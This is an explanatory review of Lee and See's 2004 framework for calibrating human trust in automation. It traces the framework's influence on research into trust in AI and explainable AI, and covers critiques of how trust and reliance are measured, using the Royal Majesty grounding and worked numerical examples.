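# The reception, influence and critiques of John D. Lee's trust calibration framework

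## What did Lee and See propose in 2004?

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to what the system can do. The idea comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines, and its best-known statement is *Trust in Automation*, a review article by John D. Lee and Katrina See (2004) of the University of Iowa. They argued that people often rely on automation too much or too little, that trust is one of the reasons, and that designers should therefore aim for trust that fits the system. The article dealt with autopilots, industrial controllers and navigation aids, and only later became a standard reference in research on trust in AI.

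One of the accidents Lee and See cite is the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in June 1995. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes out, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot could not detect the change. The officers kept plotting their position from the GPS and treated a second, independent radio system as a backup. On the second evening, lookouts reported red lights, then blue and white water ahead. The second officer took no action, and the ship ran onto a shoal about 17 miles from where he thought the ship was. Lee and See write that the ship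 drifted off course for 24 hours, but it was more than 30 according to the NTSB's timeline.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance first among the probable causes, along with poor training, flaws in the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. The board suggested in its *Safety Recommendation* letter to the Coast Guard that the officers may have seen no need for a second source of position data because the GPS had been so reliable until then.

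In a 1988 field study, Shoshana Zuboff described the opposite failure in paper mills. Operators rejected automated controllers, so the mills lost much of the benefit the controllers could have offered. One operator in her book recalled judging a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable away from them.

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had named these failures in 1997. They called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglecting or underusing it "disuse". They listed trust, mental workload and risk among the influences on use, but warned that interactions between such factors, and large differences between individuals, made use hard to predict. Bonnie Muir had written about the calibration of trust in machines in 1987, and Lee and his doctoral supervisor, Neville Moray, had published experiments on trust in 1992 and 1994. Lee and See combined this work with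 the much larger literature on trust between people.

### Trust as an attitude

Researchers in that literature disagreed about what trust was. Some defined it as an expectation about how another party will behave. The most widely used definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, treated it as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Others defined it as the state of being at risk. Lee and See defined it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals", under conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine, and trust applies only when someone depends on the agent for something.

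Lee and See took the word "attitude" from a model of behaviour by the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen. In that model, information and experience shape beliefs, beliefs lead to an attitude, the attitude inclines a person towards an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a ship's officer who believes that an autopilot has held its course on earlier voyages feels confident in it, and this confidence is trust. He then intends to leave the autopilot on, and he relies on it when he does so.

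Lee and See distinguished trusting automation from using it, mainly because a researcher who counts use as trust will attribute effects of workload or self-confidence to trust. For example, an operator may trust a controller but still run the plant by hand because there is no time to set the controller up. Another operator may doubt the controller but use it because other jobs need attention.

### What trust rests on

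Lee and Moray had proposed in 1992 that trust in automation has three bases. Performance is what the system does, including its reliability and record. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use matches their intent. Lee and See matched these to ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that Mayer and colleagues had identified in trust between people.

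The officers of the Royal Majesty had plenty of evidence about the system's performance but knew less about its process. NTSB investigators found that none of them, except possibly the navigator, seemed fully proficient with the system, and pointed to gaps in their knowledge of the dead-reckoning mode. According to the studies of interpersonal trust that Lee and See reviewed, trust can be volatile when it rests on a single basis and is usually more stable when it has several.

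Muir had expected trust in a machine to grow as it does between people, starting from predictability and ending in faith. She found roughly the reverse in a later experiment with Moray, where operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started out with faith in it. Lee and See concluded that the bases of trust are kinds of information and need not come in a fixed order. For example, a new user may have a manual but no track record to go on.

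People turn this information into trust by three routes. The analytic route is reasoning from evidence about how the system will perform. The analogical route takes less effort, because a person just puts the system in a category or goes by rules and reputation. In one experiment, false alarms had made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this. The affective route is feeling, such as unease when a machine does something unexpected. Lee and See gave it the most weight, though much of their evidence is indirect. It includes studies of gambling rather than automation, in which patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could reason normally but chose badly.

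### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See treat a system's trustworthiness as its capability, and define calibration as the correspondence between that capability and a person's trust. They draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph, with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Points above the line represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent undertrust (their word is "distrust"), which may lead to disuse.

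Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If capability varies widely and trust hardly changes, resolution is poor. Trust has functional specificity when it follows a particular function or mode instead of the system as a whole, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability over time or from one situation to another. The Royal Majesty's officers' trust had poor temporal specificity because it matched the GPS's long record but did not adjust to a change that had happened within an hour of departure.

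A hypothetical example shows why calibration alone is not enough. A diagnostic aid is right on 90% of routine cases and 50% of unusual ones, and the two kinds are equally common, so it is right 70% of the time overall. A user who trusts it at 70% on every case is calibrated on average. But this trust is 20 points too low for routine cases and 20 points too high for unusual ones, so it cannot help the user tell when to follow the aid.

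Suppose a user, working alone, would get 60% of either kind of case right, and follows the aid whenever their trust in it is higher than that. A user whose trust is 70% on every case always follows the aid and gets 70 cases out of 100 right. A more discerning user, whose trust is 90% on routine cases and 50% on unusual ones, follows the aid on the 50 routine cases (45 right) and decides alone on the 50 unusual ones (30 right). The total is 75, compared with 70 for the aid alone and 60 for the person alone. Lee and See held that appropriate trust can make a person and an aid perform better together than either does alone.

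Suppose a wary user's trust is 70% on routine cases and 30% on unusual ones. This user undertrusts the aid by 20 points on both, but makes the same choices as the discerning user and also gets 75 right. In this example, telling the cases apart matters more than having the right average level of trust.

### The feedback loop

Trust also changes with use, and the model that Lee and See built around it is a loop:

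1. A person starts with some level of trust, which may come from disposition, reputation or a description of the system.
2. Trust combines with self-confidence, workload, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the system, and the person forms an intention to use it or not.
3. The intention leads to use, unless lack of time or a set-up error prevents it.
4. Use affects what the person can observe. An operator who runs a pump by hand learns nothing about how well the automatic controller would have run it. A system that highlights possible targets on a screen is different, because even a user who ignores its advice can see how good it is.
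5. What the person observes raises or lowers trust, and the next round begins from the new level.

Small initial differences in trust can grow as the loop repeats. Suppose two operators both rate their own manual skill at 5 out of 10, but Ann rates her trust in the automatic pump at 5.2 and Ben rates his at 4.8. Ann switches it on, sees it work, and trusts it more the next day. She also checks it less often, so she may miss an occasional fault that would have lowered her trust. Ben stays on manual control and sees nothing that could change his mind. Eventually Ann uses the pump's automatic controller all the time and Ben never does, although they began with nearly the same level of trust. Lee and See offered this mechanism as a possible reason why operators in experiments differed so much. It may also help explain why trust did not fully recover when a faulty system improved.

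Much of the evidence came from a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, in which participants controlled two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. The experimenters introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly after trials with a reliable pump and fell sharply after the faults.

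These effects took several trials to work through. Lee and See wrote that a first-order differential equation can account for the pattern. The simplest equation of that type is

dT/dt = (C − T)/τ

where T is trust, C is the level that the system's current capability warrants, and τ is the time constant. The larger τ is, the more slowly trust catches up, and the lower its temporal specificity. If trust closes a third of the gap on each trial, 67% of the gap remains after one trial, 44% after two and 30% after three. This bare version treats gains and losses alike, which does not fit the ratings well, since trust fell faster than it rose.

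Lee and See reported that the 1994 study's time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. Lee's 1992 doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, gave almost the same range, 60.9% to 86.5%, for a model that combined trust with self-confidence and the biases of individual operators, so the figure should not be attributed to trust alone. Models of this kind also use past values to predict present ones, so some of the fit may reflect operators' tendency to stay with the control mode they used in the previous trial. The figure does support the claim that trust and self-confidence together closely tracked the use of automation in this simulated plant. In another of the dissertation's experiments, which bears on the loop itself, operators more often monitored the automation they did not trust.

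### Design advice and limits

Lee and See's advice to designers begins with "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Greater trust can be easy to get. They cite a survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as a physical address and photographs of the organisation, which have no obvious link to a site's quality. They recommend showing the system's past performance and how it varied with the situation, revealing intermediate results that operators can understand, stating what the system is for, and training people in its expected reliability. For the diagnostic aid above, designers would tell users which cases are unusual and how often the aid has been right on them. Lee and See also advise caution with humanlike features such as a conversational voice, which can create false expectations.

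Following this advice can make a system less capable, because the most capable system may need algorithms that its operators cannot follow. Lee and See thought that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes give better results when people use it. They called their guidance tentative and noted that little research had tested ways to show users how a changing situation affects what a system can do. Lee later revised the goal of calibrated trust.

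They also said that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Trust matters most when a system is too complex, or a situation too uncertain, for people to evaluate every option. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In a study of a navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were more confident in themselves. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

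People whose only task was to monitor automation detected almost all of its failures, but people with several tasks detected fewer, and this was true even of experienced pilots. Lee and See mention overtrust as one explanation. Moray argued instead that a busy person who rarely checks a reliable system may be dividing attention sensibly, since checking takes attention away from other tasks. We can't tell from missed failures alone which explanation is right.

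The remaining difficulty is that automation has no intentions, so it lacks the loyalty and benevolence that are central to trust between people. Lee and See replied that automation embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may attribute motives to machines anyway, especially to machines that speak. But they accepted that findings about trust between people do not necessarily apply to automation. In an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, participants could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to a supposed human operator, which was really the same controller. How participants thought others saw them affected their willingness to delegate to the supposed person but not to the machine. Their decisions to delegate were also more closely related to trust when they knew they were dealing with a machine, perhaps because they felt that they alone then had final responsibility.

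## How did their paper become a standard reference in research on trust in AI?

Researchers who measure trust in AI cite Lee and See's article more than any other work. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, collected 1,156 empirical articles from 2000 to 2023 and found that 299 of them (25.9%) cite it. A 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots by Hancock and colleagues is second, with 190 (16.4%), and Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 paper on trust in organisations is third, with 168 (14.5%). Benk and colleagues set out to exclude conventional automation, which was Lee and See's subject, so these citations come mostly from a field that the article did not address. Its influence is strong in human-computer interaction, but researchers on robots rely more on Hancock's meta-analysis, and those in law and tourism make little use of either.

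Benk and colleagues also mapped which works appear together in reference lists. Lee and See's article is near the centre of the map. It links the map's clusters, as do Mayer's paper and a 2015 review by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir. One cluster contains eight of the ten most influential works. Another contains newer works, such as the 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that introduced LIME, a popular method for explaining a model's predictions.

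Lee and See's article may have become a standard reference partly because it came early. According to *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022), it offered perhaps the first conceptual model of trust in machines, which helped many researchers clarify what trust and reliance are. Timing probably helped too, though this is an inference. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) show that publications on the subject rose steeply after 2012. By then Lee and See's definition was available, and it referred to trust in "an agent", a term that covers neural networks as well as pump controllers.

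### The route into explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of methods that show people why an AI system produced an output. DARPA, the US defence research agency, made it a funding priority with a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), which aimed to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. One intended user was an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue, knowing that many are false alarms. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a collection of software tools it produced.

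DARPA planned to fund several teams to build explainable systems and at least one to advise them on the psychology of explanation. An evaluator would measure the accuracy of the models and how much the explanations helped users. Like Lee and See before it, DARPA acknowledged the problem that the most capable systems are often the hardest to understand.

The phrase "appropriately trust" in DARPA's call sounds like Lee and See. The call's reference list includes the LIME paper, but neither Lee and See's article nor Parasuraman and Riley's. DARPA clearly shared Lee and See's goal, but the call does not show that DARPA got it from them.

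The link is clearer in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, the advice on measurement that Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) wrote for the programme. They cite Lee and See among other work on trust in automation. In their model, a good explanation improves the user's understanding of the system, and better understanding leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They expected trust to keep changing. A sceptical user might come to trust an image classifier after a good explanation, then see it make a mistake no person would make and doubt everything it produces. The questionnaires they reviewed treated trust as a fixed state, so they recommended measuring it repeatedly during an experiment.

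*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gave the field a more formal account of trust. It starts from a "contract", which is whatever the user expects the model to do, such as predicting accurately or not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's capability would change the trust. If a user trusts a model because of its polished interface, that trust is unwarranted, because making the model worse would not change it.

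Jacovi and colleagues note that other writers sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated", but trust can be one without the other. Suppose a diagnostic aid is right 70% of the time and a user trusts it at 70% because the screen looks professional. This trust falls on Lee and See's diagonal, where trust matches capability, but it is unwarranted. Another user studies the aid's record and adjusts to every change in it, but always trusts it 20 percentage points too little. This trust responds to the aid's capability, as warranted trust should, but it is badly calibrated.

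To test for warranted trust, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of it is warranted. This is close to what Lee and See called resolution, as is Jacovi and colleagues' example of a model that is right only half the time overall but does better on some kinds of case. In credit scoring, it might do better for some groups of applicants. If an explanation revealed the pattern, a loan officer would know when to believe the model, even though its accuracy had not changed.

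They concluded that XAI should also increase distrust when a model is not trustworthy, whereas many XAI researchers had assumed that explanations should raise trust. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) argue that the field neglected distrust partly because it started from Lee and See and from Hoff and Bashir, who had both drawn on Mayer's model. Some psychologists treat distrust as a separate dimension, so that a person can rely on a partner and still watch for trouble. Lee and See's graph cannot represent this because it has only one axis for trust. Visser and colleagues accept, however, that little empirical work has examined whether the two dimensions are separate.

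### Turning calibration into an experiment

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) is one of the ten most-cited studies in Benk and colleagues' collection. The researchers tested whether information about a single prediction could help people follow an AI when it was likely to be right and ignore it when it was not.

They recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants looked at profiles from 1994 US census data and guessed whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and showed how many people in ten with each attribute earned more than $50,000. The participants completed 20 practice rounds and then 40 real ones, with eight from each of five bands of AI confidence between 50% and 100%. In each round,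 they gave their own answer, saw some information about the AI, and chose whose answer to submit. They earned 5 cents for each correct answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

Half the participants saw the model's confidence, shown as the number of times in ten it would be right about similar people. The researchers also varied whether participants saw the model's prediction before choosing, and whether the model lacked a useful fact that participants had (marital status). Neither variation significantly affected how often participants chose the model's answer.

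Zhang and colleagues measured trust in two ways. The switch rate was the share of disagreements in which the person adopted the model's answer. When the model's prediction was hidden, it was instead the share of all rounds the person handed to the model. The agreement rate was the share of all rounds in which the final answer matched the model's. If a person and the model agreed from the start in 30 of the 40 rounds, and the person switched in four of the other ten, the switch rate would be 40% and the agreement rate 85%. The switch rate is stricter because it excludes agreement that involved no decision to trust the model.

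Without confidence scores, people switched at about the same rate however confident the model was. With them, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80% and apparently a little less when it was below 60%. The scores therefore helped people tell cases apart but did not make their final answers more accurate.

The likely reason is that participants had little to add. They were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level. Participants seldom disagreed with the model when its confidence was high, so they had few mistakes to correct, and their own answers were no better when its confidence was low. Better-calibrated trust helps only if the person can outperform the system on some of the cases where it is weak.

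A second experiment tested explanations by showing nine new participants a bar chart of how much each attribute had pushed the prediction up or down. The researchers compared them with nine people from the first experiment who had seen confidence scores and nine who had seen neither. Explanations did not change the switch rate, make it follow the model's confidence, or improve accuracy. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But Zhang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the explanations didn't help because they looked sensible whether or not the model was confident. Marital status often appeared as the main reason for a prediction in both cases.

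Benk and colleagues mistakenly summarise this study as finding that explanations can improve trust calibration. The improvement came from the confidence scores.

The experiment also changed the framework by treating adoption of the model's answer as trust, when Lee and See would call it reliance. And a switch rate that rises with the model's confidence is evidence of resolution more than of calibration, because it shows that people distinguished between cases but not that they followed the model as often as they should have in each.

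### A version for chatbots

Some researchers now build the comparison between trust and trustworthiness into software that uses language models. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that keeps two running scores between 0 and 1. One estimates the user's trust, mainly from whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers, with a small weight for the user's ratings. The other estimates the chatbot's trustworthiness from evidence that a human observer enters, such as a failure and its severity.

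The program subtracts the chatbot's score from the user's. If the threshold is 0.15 and the scores are 0.80 for the user and 0.60 for the chatbot, the gap of 0.20 exceeds the threshold. The program then classifies this as overtrust, warns the user and sends the language model a prompt meant to correct it. The subtraction measures distance from Lee and See's diagonal, and because the scores change during the conversation, the program also keeps part of their feedback loop.

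Ding and colleagues ran fifteen sessions on hiring, financial and legal tasks, with 144 recorded steps, to see how the system behaved, not to test whether it improved anyone's trust. They found that the trustworthiness score started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the specific task, and that setting thresholds according to risk did not make the system's interventions sensitive to risk. They also had the system respond to overtrust with explanations, but corrections, not explanations, narrowed the gap in all six cases they observed.

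They trace the first two faults to comparing two single numbers, and recommend comparing the underlying evidence instead. Lee and See's idea of functional specificity supports this recommendation. A chatbot might summarise contracts well but cite court cases badly, and one score for the whole system would hide the difference.

### What researchers kept and what they dropped

Many researchers who cite Lee and See make little use of the theory. Benk and colleagues read 128 of the most-cited articles in their collection, chosen from every discipline. Of these, 56 applied no theoretical model of trust in AI, and only six derived hypotheses from such a model. Others extended models of technology acceptance, which predict whether people will adopt a product. Benk and colleagues count Zhang's study among the six, which seems generous, since Zhang and colleagues mention Lee and See only when reviewing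 earlier work.

Researchers kept Lee and See's definition of trust more often than any other part of their paper, though many cited the definition only in an introduction. Some also changed it. Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, not a belief or a willingness, but Ding and colleagues cite them for the view that trust is a belief about what a system can do, together with a willingness to accept uncertainty and vulnerability.

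Researchers also kept the idea that trust should match capability, but they disagreed about what counts as a match. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers from 2012 to mid-2022. The most common term was "calibrated trust", which appeared in 16 papers, followed by "appropriate reliance" in eight and "warranted trust" in six. Definitions of the same term also varied between papers. Some definitions compared the system's actual performance with what the user thought it was. Under another, trust was appropriate whenever a person used a correct prediction or declined a wrong one.

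The same people can score differently under these definitions. The diagnostic aid described earlier is right on 45 of 50 routine cases and 25 of 50 unusual ones. The user who always follows it uses 70 correct predictions. The discerning user, who follows it only on routine cases, uses 45 correct predictions and declines 25 wrong ones, which also makes 70. Under the second definition, both users show appropriate trust in 70% of cases, although only the discerning user can tell routine cases from unusual ones.

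Lee and See used the terms "resolution" and "specificity" for this ability, but neither is among the eight terms that Mehrotra and colleagues list with their definitions. Jacovi and colleagues' test still depends on the idea, and Zhang and colleagues wrote of calibrating trust "on a case-by-case basis".

Researchers have paid less attention to the feedback loop between trust and use. In 88 of the 128 articles that Benk and colleagues reviewed, trust was measured only once, and a single measurement cannot show how use changes trust or how trust changes later use. Lee and See also stressed that reputation and gossip within an organisation shape people's trust in a system before they use it. Zhang's participants worked alone for half an hour, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of a doctor who has already heard from colleagues that a new diagnostic aid misses things.

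## Can trust be measured, and does it predict reliance?

Lee and See's account works only if researchers can measure trust separately from reliance. Otherwise, saying that the Royal Majesty's officers relied on the GPS because they trusted it describes the same behaviour twice. Dekker and Hollnagel raised this kind of objection in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), published the same year as Lee and See's article. They argued that human factors researchers were prone to "folk models", everyday ideas about the mind that pass for scientific explanations. Their main example was complacency, people's supposed tendency to stop checking automation that usually works.

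Dekker and Hollnagel argued that researchers who use such models swap one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into parts they can measure, that no observation can prove the models wrong, and that people apply them to situations far from their original purpose. They suggested paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to how people perform.

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the charge, which they took to cover trust in automation as well as mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They pointed to many experiments on all three concepts and argued that researchers could measure each one through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings. They also rejected the claim that no evidence could count against these concepts.

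Whether Dekker and Hollnagel were right about trust depends on how researchers measure it. If a researcher asks operators how much they trust a controller and separately records how often they use it, the prediction that more trusting operators use it more can turn out false. But if the researcher counts use as trust, the prediction can't fail, and their complaint is justified.

### How researchers measure trust

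Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it, observing their behaviour, or both. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 papers on attempts to match trust to a system's capability. Most often, researchers combined a questionnaire with a measure of behaviour, such as how often people complied with the system. A few recorded brain activity, heart signals or eye movements. Only two of the papers were about medicine, partly because many medical researchers had tried to raise trust without checking it against what the system could do.

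The questionnaires vary widely. Of the 128 highly cited articles that Benk and colleagues read, 74 used a standardised questionnaire and 35 used questions the researchers had written themselves. The most popular questionnaire appeared in only 17 articles. The others drew their measures from 51 sources, and typically only one or two articles used each source.

Researchers who report results about "trust" may not be measuring the same thing. The paper that introduced LIME did not define trust. In its experiments, participants said whether they would trust a prediction, or chose among several models. Choi and Ji, in a 2015 study of self-driving cars, adapted their questions from research on online shopping. Benk and colleagues wonder whether trust is just a "convenient word", a concern that Robert Hoffman had raised in 2017.

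Some experiments may not involve trust at all. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed 83 papers and found that researchers often left out parts of the definition of trust when they designed their experiments. Trust requires vulnerability, so participants need something to lose if the AI is wrong. Zhang and colleagues' participants lost 2 cents for each wrong answer, which made them only slightly vulnerable.

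### The most popular questionnaire

Jiun-Yin Jian and three colleagues at the State University of New York at Buffalo created the questionnaire that Benk and colleagues found most often. Its journal version dates from 2000, but Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, had already described how they built it. Earlier questionnaires had started from theories of trust. Jian and colleagues started from what people mean by the word, and worked in three steps:

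1. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English described trust and distrust in writing and judged whether each of 138 words was related to trust. The researchers dropped irrelevant and ambiguous words, added new ones from the descriptions, and ended up with 96.
2. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some had trust between people in mind, some had automated systems, and some had trust in general.
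3. Thirty people compared the 30 words that had the strongest positive or negative links to trust. They rated the similarity of every possible pair, 435 in all.

The researchers then used cluster analysis, which groups items by similarity, to sort the words into 12 groups, and wrote a statement for each. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7. Seven of the statements are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system". Some of the groups were odd. For example, "The system is reliable" represents a group that included "reliability" and "trustworthy", but also "friendship" and "love".

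None of these steps involved using an automated system. They show which words people associate with trust, but not whether someone's score goes up when they trust a system more. Jian and colleagues knew this and called the scale "proposed". To validate it, they suggested making a system worse and checking whether people's scores and their reliance both fell. Benk and colleagues note that Jian's team did not validate the scale themselves.

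Agreement with one statement, "I am familiar with the system", is a doubtful sign of trust. Someone who has learned over many years that a diagnostic aid is unreliable could rate the statement 7 out of 7, which would raise their trust score.

Jian and colleagues' conclusion that trust and distrust are opposites and need only one scale is also open to question. They found that the more strongly people linked a word to trust, the less they linked it to distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. But the correlation compared the average ratings of words, and different people had rated the words for trust and for distrust. Although it shows that the two terms have opposite meanings, it doesn't rule out the possibility, raised by Visser and colleagues, that a person can trust a system in some ways and be wary of it in others. The German version of the questionnaire comes with a recommendation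 to score trust and distrust separately, so its results are hard to compare with those from the English one.

A single score can also hide the reasons for a person's level of trust. Many trust questionnaires distinguish between performance, process and purpose, the three bases of trust in Lee and See's account, but Wischnewski and colleagues found that few researchers analysed them separately. Two papers that did so found that the same intervention affected the three differently.

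### Comparing trust with capability

Calibration is a relation between trust and capability, so even a perfect trust questionnaire would not measure it. Wischnewski and colleagues found three ways of measuring calibration.

Researchers most often test calibration by comparing people who have used systems of different reliability. They conclude that trust is calibrated if people trust a system that is right 90% of the time more than one that is right 60% of the time. But this shows only that people rank the two systems correctly, and they could still overtrust both.

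The underlying problem is that a questionnaire score and a reliability percentage have no common scale. Suppose users give the 60% system an average score of 4.5 out of 7. If a score of 1 means 0% and 7 means 100%, then 4.5 means 58%, and their trust is almost exactly right. But on a yes/no task, a system that guesses is right half the time, so 1 could just as well mean 50%. Then 4.5 means 79%, and the users overtrust the system by 19 points. The questionnaire provides no basis for choosing between these conversions, but Lee and See's diagonal requires one.

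Other researchers calculate the correlation between trust and reliability. Stephanie Merritt and colleagues, for instance, varied a system's reliability and measured how much each person's trust changed with it. They called this "trust sensitivity", which resembles what Lee and See called resolution. The correlation can be high even when trust is consistently too high or too low. If people expect three systems to be right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the true figures are 80%, 70% and 60%, the correlation is perfect but every estimate is 10 points too high.

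Asking people for percentages, as in this example, gives trust and capability the same unit. But the answers are beliefs about performance, which in Lee and See's account lead to trust and are distinct from it.

In 18 of the papers, researchers compared people's behaviour with the ideal. In a study by Jensen and colleagues, participants searched a set of images for dangerous vehicles. They could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid, and they earned credit for speed and accuracy. Because the researchers knew how reliable the aid was, they could work out how many images a participant should hand over. In one condition, handing over 18 counted as overtrust and handing over 10 as undertrust. This method measures how far reliance is from the ideal, but the difference may not reflect trust, because a participant might hand over 18 images just to save effort.

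### Does trust predict reliance?

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance, and found that the correlation between them across people was, on average, quite low. People who trusted automation more did not necessarily rely on it more, so it matters which of the two researchers measure. Christopher Wickens was one of the three researchers who defended trust against the folk-model charge in 2008.

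Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), gave detailed figures from a similar review. The average correlation between trust and reliance, weighted by study size, was 0.15 (0.13 in her discussion of the results), so trust accounted for about 2% (0.15 squared) of the variation in people's reliance. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23, in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with the simulated pasteurisation plant, to 0.71, in an experiment with six participants. All three correlations that Patton took from Lee and Moray's experiment were negative.

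Poor questionnaires probably explain only part of the weak correlation between trust and reliance. Random error in measurement makes a correlation look weaker than it is, and statisticians can correct for this. But if the measures of trust and reliance each had a reliability of 0.7, where 1 means no random error, the correction would raise the correlation only from 0.15 to 0.21.

These results can be consistent with the models described earlier, in which trust and self-confidence accounted for at least 60% of the variance in operators' use of automation, because those models tracked operators over time, whereas Patton compared people with one another. If a system improves, for example, an expert's trust might rise from 5 to 6 and her use of the system from 30% to 50% of the time, while a novice's trust rises from 3 to 4 and his use from 70% to 90%. Both use the system more as their trust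 grows, but the expert uses it less than the novice despite trusting it more, because she is more confident in her own skill.

Experiments that changed the automation's reliability fit this explanation. Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability increased both trust and reliance, but increased trust ratings twice as fast. The ratio depends on how one converts ratings and behaviour to a common scale. Several studies that Patton reviewed used statistical models to test whether reliability raised trust and reliance independently, and found that reliability affected reliance partly through trust.

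In Patton's experiment with a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence was lower. In another of her experiments, perceived workload also affected people's use of automation. Lee and See's model includes both self-confidence and workload.

Lee and See wrote that trust "guides, but does not determine, reliance", so a low correlation between trust and reliance does not refute them. Such a correlation is a bigger problem for the many researchers who have used reliance as a measure of trust, and for anyone who hopes to identify overreliant users with a questionnaire. Patton suggests that trust would matter even if it had little effect on reliance. An operator who has to rely on a system they don't trust may feel more stress, and may check it so often that they neglect other work.

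The claim that trust "guides" reliance is vague enough to fit almost any correlation between the two, so Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint applies here too. Lee and See's claim that trust matters most in complex or uncertain conditions is more precise, since it implies a higher correlation in those conditions. Patton could not test this properly because few studies reported what she needed. She looked instead for an effect of workload, a related question, but the three usable studies gave conflicting results.

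Eye movements might be a better sign of trust than reliance is. Patton found that people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. That average comes from only three correlations, from studies with 35 and six participants.

### Measuring reliance directly

Many researchers who study AI advice now measure reliance in its own right, much as Dekker and Hollnagel would have wanted. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such studies, most published since 2023. In 20 of them, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. Some researchers counted how often people agreed with the AI or, like Zhang and colleagues, how often they switched to its answer, but these counts don't distinguish right advice from wrong advice.

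For example, suppose a person and an AI separately answer the same 100 yes/no questions. Both are right on 45, only the AI is right on 25, only the person is right on 15, and both are wrong on 15. The AI therefore gets 70 right and the person gets 60, and they disagree on 40.

Two users start with these answers. User A follows the AI on 20 of the 25 questions where only the AI is right and on 9 of the 15 where only the person is right. A gets 71 right (45 + 20 + 6), more than the person or the AI alone. User B follows the AI on 14 of the 25 questions where only the AI is right and on all 15 where only the person is right. B gets 59 right (45 + 14 + 0), fewer than either alone. Both users followed the AI in 29 of the 40 disagreements, so their switch rates are identical.

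In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that distinguish these users. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the AI's answer, among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their own answer, among cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

| | Followed the AI (of 40 disagreements) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right answers (of 100) |
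|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 29 | 80% | 40% | 71 |
| User B | 29 | 56% | 0% | 59 |
| Always follows the AI | 40 | 100% | 0% | 70 |
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 0% | 100% | 60 |

Someone who followed the AI in 29 randomly chosen disagreements would get about 67 right on average. User A therefore has some ability to tell good advice from bad, while User B does worse than chance.

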